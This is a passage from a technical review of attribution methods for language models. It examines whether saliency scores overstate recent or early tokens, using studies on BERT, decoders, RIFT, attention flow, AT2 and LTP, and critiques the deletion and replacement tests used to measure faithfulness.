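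He also varied the counting network's saturation, or how close its units were to their limits. For the string "accb", the three gradient-based methods gave less attribution to the a and more to the b as saturation increased, although the network classified strings the same way throughout. The strength of the recency pattern can therefore change even when the classifications don't. At high saturation, gradient times input gave zero to every letter, while integrated gradients still produced scores.

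Some artefacts did not favour the end of the input. On a network that predicts the next closing bracket, all the gradient-based methods gave every input a score of zero, while relevance propagation identified the matching bracket. On a network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, the gradient scores were always zero because Hao summed the gradient's components, which were equal and opposite. Using the gradient norm would have avoided the cancellation.

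Knowing a network's procedure does not always determine the right attribution scores. Hao expected both a's in "aacb" to receive credit, but erasure on the counting network gave each of them zero because the other was enough on its own. This is the problem of dividing credit between interchangeable words. Hao's networks are also probably more saturated than most trained networks, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

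### Random labels

Another way to control the information is to remove it. In one experiment, *Explanation Bias is a Product* randomly assigned labels to sequences of 20 tokens, so neither the tokens nor their positions could predict the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another consisted of full stops and commas, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences.

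The researchers trained BERT (110 million parameters) and the more recent ModernBERT (149 million) ten times on each dataset, with different random seeds. As expected, the models performed at about chance level. For each test sequence, the researchers recorded which token had the highest score under six methods:

- plain gradients and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input
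- LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in output
- Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of words.

They then compared how often each position came first, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The three bias measures were the average distance between runs with different seeds, the distance between the combined distribution over all ten runs and a uniform one, and a method's average distance from the other five methods.

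The table gives the distance from a uniform distribution over positions. A method that always picked the first of 20 positions would score about 0.9.

| Method | Words and full stops: BERT, ModernBERT | Full stops and commas: BERT, ModernBERT | Different punctuation marks: BERT, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.30, 0.05 |
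| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.31, 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. On ModernBERT it strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence, whereas the position bias on BERT was mostly towards the end. Scores also depended on the model. The same method on the same punctuation marks scored 0.44 with BERT and only 0.05 with ModernBERT.

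The researchers conclude that, since they controlled for words and positions, the bias should come from the method and not from the model. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. Random labels give the model no reason to rely on one position more than another, but its output may still depend more on some positions. Pre-training or fitting 8,000 random labels could have caused this. The researchers also describe the distance from uniform as a mixture of model bias and method bias.

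Disagreement between methods is better evidence. On full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66 on ModernBERT and LIME scored 0.07, so they cannot both show how strongly the model depends on each position. But both could still be accurate, because a gradient measures the response to small changes and LIME measures the response to removing whole words.

Counting only the highest-scoring token also exaggerates small differences. If the first of 20 positions always scored 0.06 and the others scored slightly below 0.05 each, only the first would ever be counted, and the bias would look almost total even though the scores are nearly equal.

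To check faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-scoring token and found that the probability of the correct label hardly changed on average. With random labels, however, the average change would be close to zero even if the token had a large effect, because a shift towards one label raises the probability of the correct label in half of cases and lowers it in the other half. The absolute change in probability would have been more informative.

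BERT's slight bias towards the last sentence appeared in a second experiment, in which both models had learned to recognise texts that describe causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. The data included all six orders of the same three sentences, so a sentence that determined the prediction in every order would be last in only a third of them. The bias was strongest for texts without any causal statement, where no phrase indicates the correct class.

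These results provide little direct evidence about recency in decoders. BERT reads in both directions and usually classifies from the vector of a special token placed before the text. The last word has no more direct a path to that output than any other word, so the direct residual path that favours the last token in a decoder cannot explain why BERT's scores tend to be higher towards the end.

### A password hidden in irrelevant text

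Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested decoder language models. They hid a short message, such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in a long passage of unrelated text and asked for the password at the end of the prompt. "Hagazin" is an invented name, so the model could not know the answer from training. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed the answer token to the prompt and calculated

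$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt, message and query}}{\text{score on all tokens}}$$

The researchers varied the length of the unrelated text and averaged the results over messages placed between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. For Llama-2-7B, every method's hit ratio fell as the prompt grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The best existing method was AT2, which comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* and estimates a token's influence with a linear model. Its hit ratio fell from 21 to 7 per cent. With 10,000-token prompts, all the existing methods scored below 6 per cent on the study's two other models.

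Much of this fall would occur even if the methods were equally good at every length. Suppose that a method gives each of 100 relevant tokens a weight of 1 and each irrelevant token a weight of 0.05, a ratio of twenty to one at any length. With 400 irrelevant tokens, the hit ratio is $100 / (100 + 20)$, or 83 per cent. With 10,000, it is $100 / (100 + 500)$, or 17 per cent.

The published results allow a correction for length. Equal scores for all tokens would give a hit ratio of 7.5 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 3.75 per cent at 2,000, which implies about 75 relevant tokens in each prompt. From this one can calculate how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average irrelevant one:

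| Prompt length | Gradient norm: hit ratio, relative score | AT2: hit ratio, relative score | ABO: hit ratio, relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5%, 1.6 | 21.2%, 3.3 | 41.8%, 8.8 |
| 2,000 | 8.2%, 2.3 | 18.3%, 5.7 | 31.7%, 11.9 |
| 3,000 | 4.4%, 1.8 | 12.3%, 5.5 | 25.5%, 13.4 |
| 4,000 | 2.3%, 1.2 | 6.6%, 3.7 | 18.8%, 12.1 |

The relative scores do not fall steadily. AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000, although its hit ratio dropped by two thirds. The gradient norm was poor at every length. For several methods, the falling hit ratio mainly reflects the larger number of irrelevant tokens, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a collapse in accuracy. The drop is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to know what share of the total credit belongs to a passage.

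Their own method, ABO, adds an adjustable amount to the attention each token receives and searches for the amounts that make the answer most probable, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The result shows which tokens would support the answer if the model attended to them more, which is slightly different from showing which tokens the model actually used. The penalty itself also helps concentrate the scores on a few tokens.

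The hit ratio does not isolate recency, because it counts the query at the end of the prompt as relevant. A method that always gave all its credit to the last ten tokens would score 100 per cent without finding the password. So would a method that always credited the first ten tokens, which belong to the system prompt. The query is relevant in that the model could not answer without it, but a test for recency should score the query and the message separately.

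Even so, the low hit ratios limit how strong the recency pattern can have been. The hit ratio includes the score of the query, which has about 20 tokens in the example. With the gradient norm, which has no negative scores, the query therefore received at most 11.5 per cent of the total at 1,000 tokens and at most 2.3 per cent at 4,000. That could still be several times what an even split across tokens would give it, but most of the credit went elsewhere. In an example the researchers show for AT2, much of the credit went to common function words and punctuation in the unrelated text.

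The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer. That text doesn't contain the password, but it may change the model's confidence, and an attribution of the answer's score could legitimately reflect that. Position also affected the model's own behaviour. When the prompt contained three messages with different passwords, the model consistently preferred the first, so a faithful attribution in that case should favour the earliest message.

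A ranking with a low hit ratio can still be useful. On a multiple-choice reading task with QWen3-14B, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the tokens. Accuracy was 80 per cent with gradient-norm scores and 46 per cent with random deletion. But at higher deletion rates, random deletion reduced accuracy to zero, which is worse than guessing, so it probably also removed parts of the question or the answer options. If these came at the end of the prompt, a method that only favoured recent tokens would have kept them and done well.

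### What each design can decide

| Design | What the researchers know | What the result can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved blocks, Ismail and colleagues | Which inputs reveal the class | Whether scores follow these inputs, if accuracy is high | Which part of the block the network uses |
| Hand-set weights, Hao | The procedure the network carries out | Whether a method can miss inputs that the network uses | How often this happens in trained models |
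| Random labels, *Explanation Bias is a Product* | That no position predicts the label | Whether methods and models differ in the positions they favour | Whether a preference belongs to the model or the method |
| Hidden password, Zhang and colleagues | Where the answer is | How much of the score falls on irrelevant text | Whether the final words get too much credit |

The clearest proof of an artefact comes from small LSTMs, while the only test on large decoders counts the final words as the correct attribution. A modified password test could address this by keeping the prompt length and the query fixed, moving only the message, and reporting the message's score at each position. The model can get an invented password only from the message, so if it keeps answering correctly while the message's score fades with distance, the attribution method is the most likely cause. The model might still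 depend less on a distant message, for instance if its confidence drops. Researchers could check for this by changing the password at each position and measuring how much the answer's log-probability changes.

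## Do attributions match the effect of changing a word

Grammar and constructed tasks show which word should matter to a prediction, but a given model may rely on a different word. The usual way to test an attribution against the model's behavior is to change each word in turn, record the change in the target score, and check whether the attribution ranks the words in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

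This comparison treats the effect of changing a word as the correct answer, so the method of changing words needs checking too. Changing a word can affect the prediction for reasons that have little to do with the information the word carries, especially when the word comes just before the prediction.

### Four ways to take a word away

| Intervention | Positions of the other words | Main side effect | If the word is the last one |
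|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Shift by one | Often breaks the grammar | The next token fills a different place in the sentence |
| Blank it with a zero embedding | Unchanged | The model receives a vector that no text produces | The model predicts from a blank starting vector |
| Replace it with a word of the same class | Unchanged if the number of tokens is the same | The result depends on the substitute | The sentence usually stays grammatical |
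| Average over likely substitutes | Unchanged if the number of tokens is the same | Predictable words score near zero | No later words narrow down the substitutes |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.3 after "The key to the cabinets", the earlier example. Without "cabinets", the text ends in "the" and the next word should be a noun, so the probability of "is" might fall to 0.0001, a drop of 8 nats in log probability. Deleting "key" leaves "The to the cabinets", which is ungrammatical, but a verb can still follow it. If the probability falls to 0.1, the drop is only 1.1 nats, so "cabinets" matters far more than "key" when importance is measured by deletion.

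Replacing the words instead of deleting them reverses the order of their effects. Changing "cabinets" to "shelves" might lower the probability of "is" to 0.28, a loss of 0.07 nats, while changing "key" to "keys" might lower it to 0.03, a loss of 2.3 nats. The deletion result is still true of the model, which needs a noun in that position to predict a verb. But almost any noun would work, so the 8-nat loss depends very little on the word being "cabinets".

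Deleting a word also changes the positions of other words. In a model with relative position encodings such as RoPE, every word before the gap moves one step closer to the prediction, and with absolute encodings, every word after the gap gets a new position number. One step rarely matters much, but deleting a long passage can move a distant instruction hundreds of positions closer.

*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) measured how unnatural deletion makes a text. For 10,000 snippets of Wikipedia, the researchers computed BERT's embeddings of the original, of a version without one random sentence, and of a version without the same number of words picked at random. As a group, the embeddings moved 8.6 from the originals when scattered words were deleted and 4.1 when whole sentences were. Deleting scattered words breaks links within sentences, such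 as the one between a verb and its subject, whereas removing a sentence leaves the others intact. Scattered deletions also damage many sentences at once, so some of the difference may come from lost meaning, but the comparison favours removing whole sentences when the question allows it.

Blanking a word keeps the other words in their positions but has a similar problem. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue that replacing a token with zeros puts the sentence outside the distribution of the training data and so yields misleading interpretations. They propose averaging over possible tokens instead.

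### Averaging over substitutes

A single substitute can mislead. Changing "key" to "lock" leaves the subject singular and would hardly affect "is", so a researcher who tried only "lock" might conclude that the model ignores the subject. Averaging over many substitutes reduces this dependence on one choice:

$$A_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with word $w$ in position $i$, and $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the text. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) takes these probabilities from a separate language model, which mostly proposes words that keep the sentence grammatical. It also notes that this approach is limited because the surrounding words restrict the choice of substitute, as when a preposition allows only certain verbs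 before it, and because a substitute must fill exactly one position even where a longer or shorter phrase would be natural.

A decoder gives probabilities only for the next token, so its output doesn't directly show which words fit a gap in the middle of a text. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get these substitutes from the model under study. For each candidate, they multiply its probability given the words before the gap by the probability of the words after the gap given that candidate, then divide by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

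The candidates include the original word, so a score near zero can mean that the word is easy to guess, even if the model relies on it. Suppose the context makes the original word 95 per cent likely, and every substitute would halve the probability of the response. The average probability of the response is then $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$ of the original, and the score, which is the difference in log-probability, is 0.025 nats. Forcing a substitution would lower the log-probability by 0.69 nats. In tests with seven prompts and eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible alternatives, except in the older models.

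This could produce a recency pattern on its own. Words on both sides narrow down what can fill a gap in the middle of a prompt, but only the preceding words narrow down the last one. If the last word is only 20 per cent likely in its context, and every substitute again halves the probability of the response, its score is 0.51 nats. That is twenty times the score of the predictable word, even though replacing either word has the same effect. Leaving the original word out of the average would remove this difference.

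### Two replacements for every word

Jin and colleagues, who counted routes to explain why rollout favours early words, also tested whether attributions match the effect of replacing words. They used three Qwen3 models (two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their main results come from 576 prompts that they had not used to develop their method.

Of these, 448 were retrieval tasks with a single letter as the answer. A prompt might contain records such as "river: M" among irrelevant prose, and the model had to give the letter for one key. In a harder version, the key led to a word and that word led to the letter. In another, each key appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to give the first of the two letters. The remaining 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, each with a one-word answer that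 the model had got right.

The researchers chose 12 words in each prompt and replaced each one twice, with different random substitutes. In the retrieval tasks, they replaced each letter, key or filler word with another of the same kind. The target score was the logit of the answer minus the logit of a letter that appeared nowhere as a value. In the Wikipedia paragraphs, they used random words with the same capitalisation as substitutes, and the target score was the log-probability of the answer. Matching only the capitalisation does not preserve grammar, so these texts were probably less natural than the altered retrieval prompts. A word's effect was the average absolute change in the target score over its two replacements.

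Replacing each word twice, with different random substitutes, shows how much the measured effect depends on the substitute. If the two substitutes gave completely different rankings of the 12 words, there would be no stable effect for an attribution to predict. The rankings had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset, which is enough to show a real effect but also means that a single replacement per word is a noisy measurement.

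### Scoring by the single best route

RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, treats the decoder as an electrical network in which attention weights conduct influence. The conductance $c_l$ of a link in layer $l$ is the matching entry of standard rollout's matrix for that layer. The resistance of a link is $1/c_l$, and a route that passes through one link per layer has the sum of its links' resistances. A word's score depends only on its easiest route to the answer position:

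$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{l} 1/c_l}$$

Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 to a route's resistance per layer, and moving to another position adds 2 divided by the attention weight. In a 28-layer model, a word that the answer position attends to once with a weight of 0.5 has a route with a resistance of at most $27 \times 2 + 4 = 58$. With a weight of 0.01, the resistance could be as high as $54 + 200 = 254$. A single small attention weight is enough to give a route high resistance, and having trillions of other high-resistance routes doesn't make up for it.

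The algorithm finds the best routes by starting at the last layer and working down. At each position, it picks the next step that gives the lowest total resistance to the answer, using the totals already computed for the layer above. This takes 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt, while measuring replacement effects takes one run of the model for each token.

The correlation between RIFT and the measured effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the nine datasets. The table gives averages by task. Word distance ranks words by how close they are to the answer. Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much influence could pass from a word to the answer.

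| Task | Prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Word distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one key | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up in two steps | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first value | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Jin and colleagues chose their 27 comparisons before measuring any effects on these prompts, and RIFT beat distance, rollout and attention flow in all of them. Gradient times input, which they tested only on the retrieval tasks, scored 0.18 to 0.33.

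They also report that RIFT predicts a single replacement 77 to 96 per cent as well as another replacement does. These percentages overstate how close RIFT is to perfect, because two replacements disagree partly through noise in both, whereas a perfect attribution would have no noise of its own. Under the usual model of measurement error, if two noisy measurements correlate at $r$, the true value correlates with each of them at $\sqrt r$. An agreement of 0.65 gives 0.81, and RIFT reached 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions. The formula is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but Jin and colleagues similarly estimate a limit of 0.86 to 0.91 for the average of two replacements, and conclude that there is room for improvement.

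Much of the correlation comes from distinguishing relevant records from irrelevant ones. In the retrieval tasks, marking the words of the relevant records would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. In the Wikipedia questions, marking the answer and the words it shares with the question gave about 0.6, and RIFT's correlation was higher. RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 prompts.

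The electrical analogy may also matter less than looking for one strong link. In at least 94 per cent of prompts, the best route for the word that held the answer moved between positions only once. Ranking words by the largest attention weight they received from the answer position, averaged over heads, did only 0.03 to 0.20 worse than RIFT.

### Attention flow and the last few words

In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 words exactly from earliest to latest. This happens because all flow must enter the answer position through links in the last layer, and flow from a word can use the links from its own position and all later ones. An earlier word can therefore use every link available to a later word and more, so its maximum flow is at least as large, whatever the words are.

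The replacement effects had almost no relation to position. Their correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.19 and 0.12 in each dataset. Attention flow was therefore measuring something that the models' answers did not depend on. This is a very clear case of an estimator artefact in a trained decoder, though it favours early words rather than recent ones.

The researchers' choice of 12 words matters for recency. In the retrieval tasks, they took words from the relevant records, other records and the filler text. In the Wikipedia prompts, they took the answer word, words that the paragraph shares with the question, and random words from the paragraph. They took none from the question itself or from the cue for the answer, so the last few tokens of the prompt appear not to have been scored. The distance score, which is one divided by the distance to the answer position, is also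 undefined at the answer position.

So the study can't show whether attributions overstate the importance of the last few words. The models may have depended on the end of the question more than on all 12 words together, and the results would not reveal this. The study found no effect of position among words within the supporting text, partly because the researchers built the prompts so that the relevant record could be almost anywhere.

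RIFT might do badly on the final token. A route from the last position to the answer doesn't have to move between positions, a step that greatly lowers the score of every other word's route. Unless other words attend to themselves much more strongly, the last token will get the highest score whatever it is. A test that included the last token would show whether changing it affects the prediction enough to justify that score.

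### Distance as a baseline

An attribution method meant to find the words a model relies on should predict the effects of replacing words better than distance alone does. Suppose that replacing each of the last five words of a text, starting with the nearest to the prediction, changes the target score by 3, 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking the words from nearest to farthest gives a rank correlation of 0.9 with these effects. If an attribution method also reached 0.9, that score would not show that the method captures anything about the words' content.

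The usual comparison with random scores does not catch this, because nearby words do matter more on average in ordinary text, so any method with a built-in bias toward them will beat chance. Testing on a single arrangement of the text is not enough either. In the two-step lookups, the relevant records were often right before the question, and distance reached 0.50. Attention flow scored −0.50 there because it is distance in reverse. If the records had always been at the start of the prompt, attention flow would have looked like a good method.

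When a model relies only on the nearest words, even a faithful attribution will resemble distance and cannot do much better than the baseline. Such text can't distinguish a faithful method from one that only measures distance, so the methods need to be tested on other text. Researchers can move the informative words around, as in the retrieval prompts, or compare words at the same distance in different sentences and check whether the ones with higher scores have larger effects. The second approach works on running text, where distance should be much harder to beat than it was for Jin and colleagues.

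### Controlling how much text remains

Many faithfulness tests change several words at once. They remove the words with the highest scores and check that the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check that it stays the same (sufficiency). In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in a popular version of these tests, which uses the scores as probabilities. If a word's score is 0.7, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding 70 per cent of the time and otherwise sets it to zero. The test then measures how much closer the output is to the original than it would be with every embedding set to zero.

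A method that gives all words high scores therefore keeps more of the text and gets a better result. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was large:

| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
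| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention. Their correction raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For instance, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 but leaves their order unchanged. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each value, and compare methods by the area under the curve.

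They applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat several established methods, and most methods had an advantage over them only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead was due to a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four, it averaged 0.55, slightly behind value zeroing and attention.

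On that dataset, all methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40, where 1 means the output moved as far from the original as it does when the whole input is blank. Blanking part of the text thus changed the output more than blanking all of it, which shows how strange blanked inputs can be. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their perturbed inputs may still differ from natural text. They also propose a version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values, so that the result reflects the missing content and not changes in attention.

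The correction controls how many words remain but not where they are. At $\pi = 0.05$, an attribution that favours the end of a 100-word prompt keeps about five neighbouring words, which may be enough for the model to predict what kind of word comes next. An attribution that selects five informative words scattered across the prompt loses the grammar. Running the same test on word distance, at the same $\pi$, would show how much of a method's sufficiency comes from position alone.

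### Leaving the final words alone

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) deals with the grammar problem by excluding the end of the prompt from the test. Its method, LTP, carries the unembedding vector of the predicted token backwards through the layers while holding the activations from the original run fixed. At the bottom, this gives one vector for each input position, and a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector at its position. At each attention head, LTP assigns half of the credit to the content the head moved and half to the queries and keys that determined where it attended.

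The researchers tested LTP by setting embeddings to zero in order of score. For questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and for film reviews, they zeroed only tokens in the paragraph or review. They say this avoids artefacts from cutting off sentences just before the target. In a third dataset of short factual statements for the model to complete, they could zero any ordinary token, including the last.

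The table gives recovery minus disruption for Llama-3.1-8B. Recovery is the probability of the correct token when only the top-scoring tokens remain, and disruption is its probability when those tokens are blank. Both are percentages averaged over different numbers of tokens.

| Method | Factual statements | Wikipedia questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
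| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP did best here, though not on every model. Average attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, and a method called DePass beat it on factual statements with Qwen3-4B.

Rollout was worse than random only on the factual statements, where the test included the final words. Rollout tends to rank those words low, which would explain the result if a model needs them for a sensible continuation. The datasets also differ in other ways, including length, so this explanation is tentative. Jantsch and colleagues did not measure the artefact they wanted to avoid, which they could have done by running the Wikipedia test both with and without the final words.

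Excluding those words is reasonable for finding out which parts of a paragraph a model used. But it also removes the words the recency pattern is about, so a method could give the question's last word a hundred times too much credit without changing its result.

### Learning from ablations

AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns to predict the effects of interventions. Its score for a token is a weighted sum of the attention that the token receives while the model writes the response:

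$$A_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, a_{l,h}(i)$$

Here $a_{l,h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers made 32 altered copies of each of 2,000 examples, removing each token with probability one half. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the probability of the original response. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run.

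Removing half of the tokens at random also reveals repeated information that removing one token at a time does not. When either of two copies of a name is enough for the answer, keeping one copy raises the chance of the answer from one half to one, because the other is missing half of the time. Each copy therefore gets a score of ½. However, AT2 learns from texts with half of their tokens missing, where a word may have a different effect than in the intact text.

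The evaluation of AT2 used 400 examples from each of several datasets, including news summaries and questions about long documents, with models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two measures were the drop in the log-probability of the response after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random removals. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention, and performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs each time.

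AT2 predicts the effects of removal well in these tests, which use the same kind of removal it trains on. But if removal exaggerates the importance of words that hold a sentence together, AT2 will learn to exaggerate it too. The researchers did not include word distance as a baseline. When they attributed responses to a given context, they scored only that context, which comes before the question in their prompts.

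AT2 removes a token less disruptively than blanking does. It uses an attention mask to stop every head from reading the token, which leaves the other positions unchanged and needs no artificial embedding. However, a mask cannot remove the last token before the prediction, because that token's direct residual path bypasses attention. Measuring how much a model relies on that word requires replacing it with another word.
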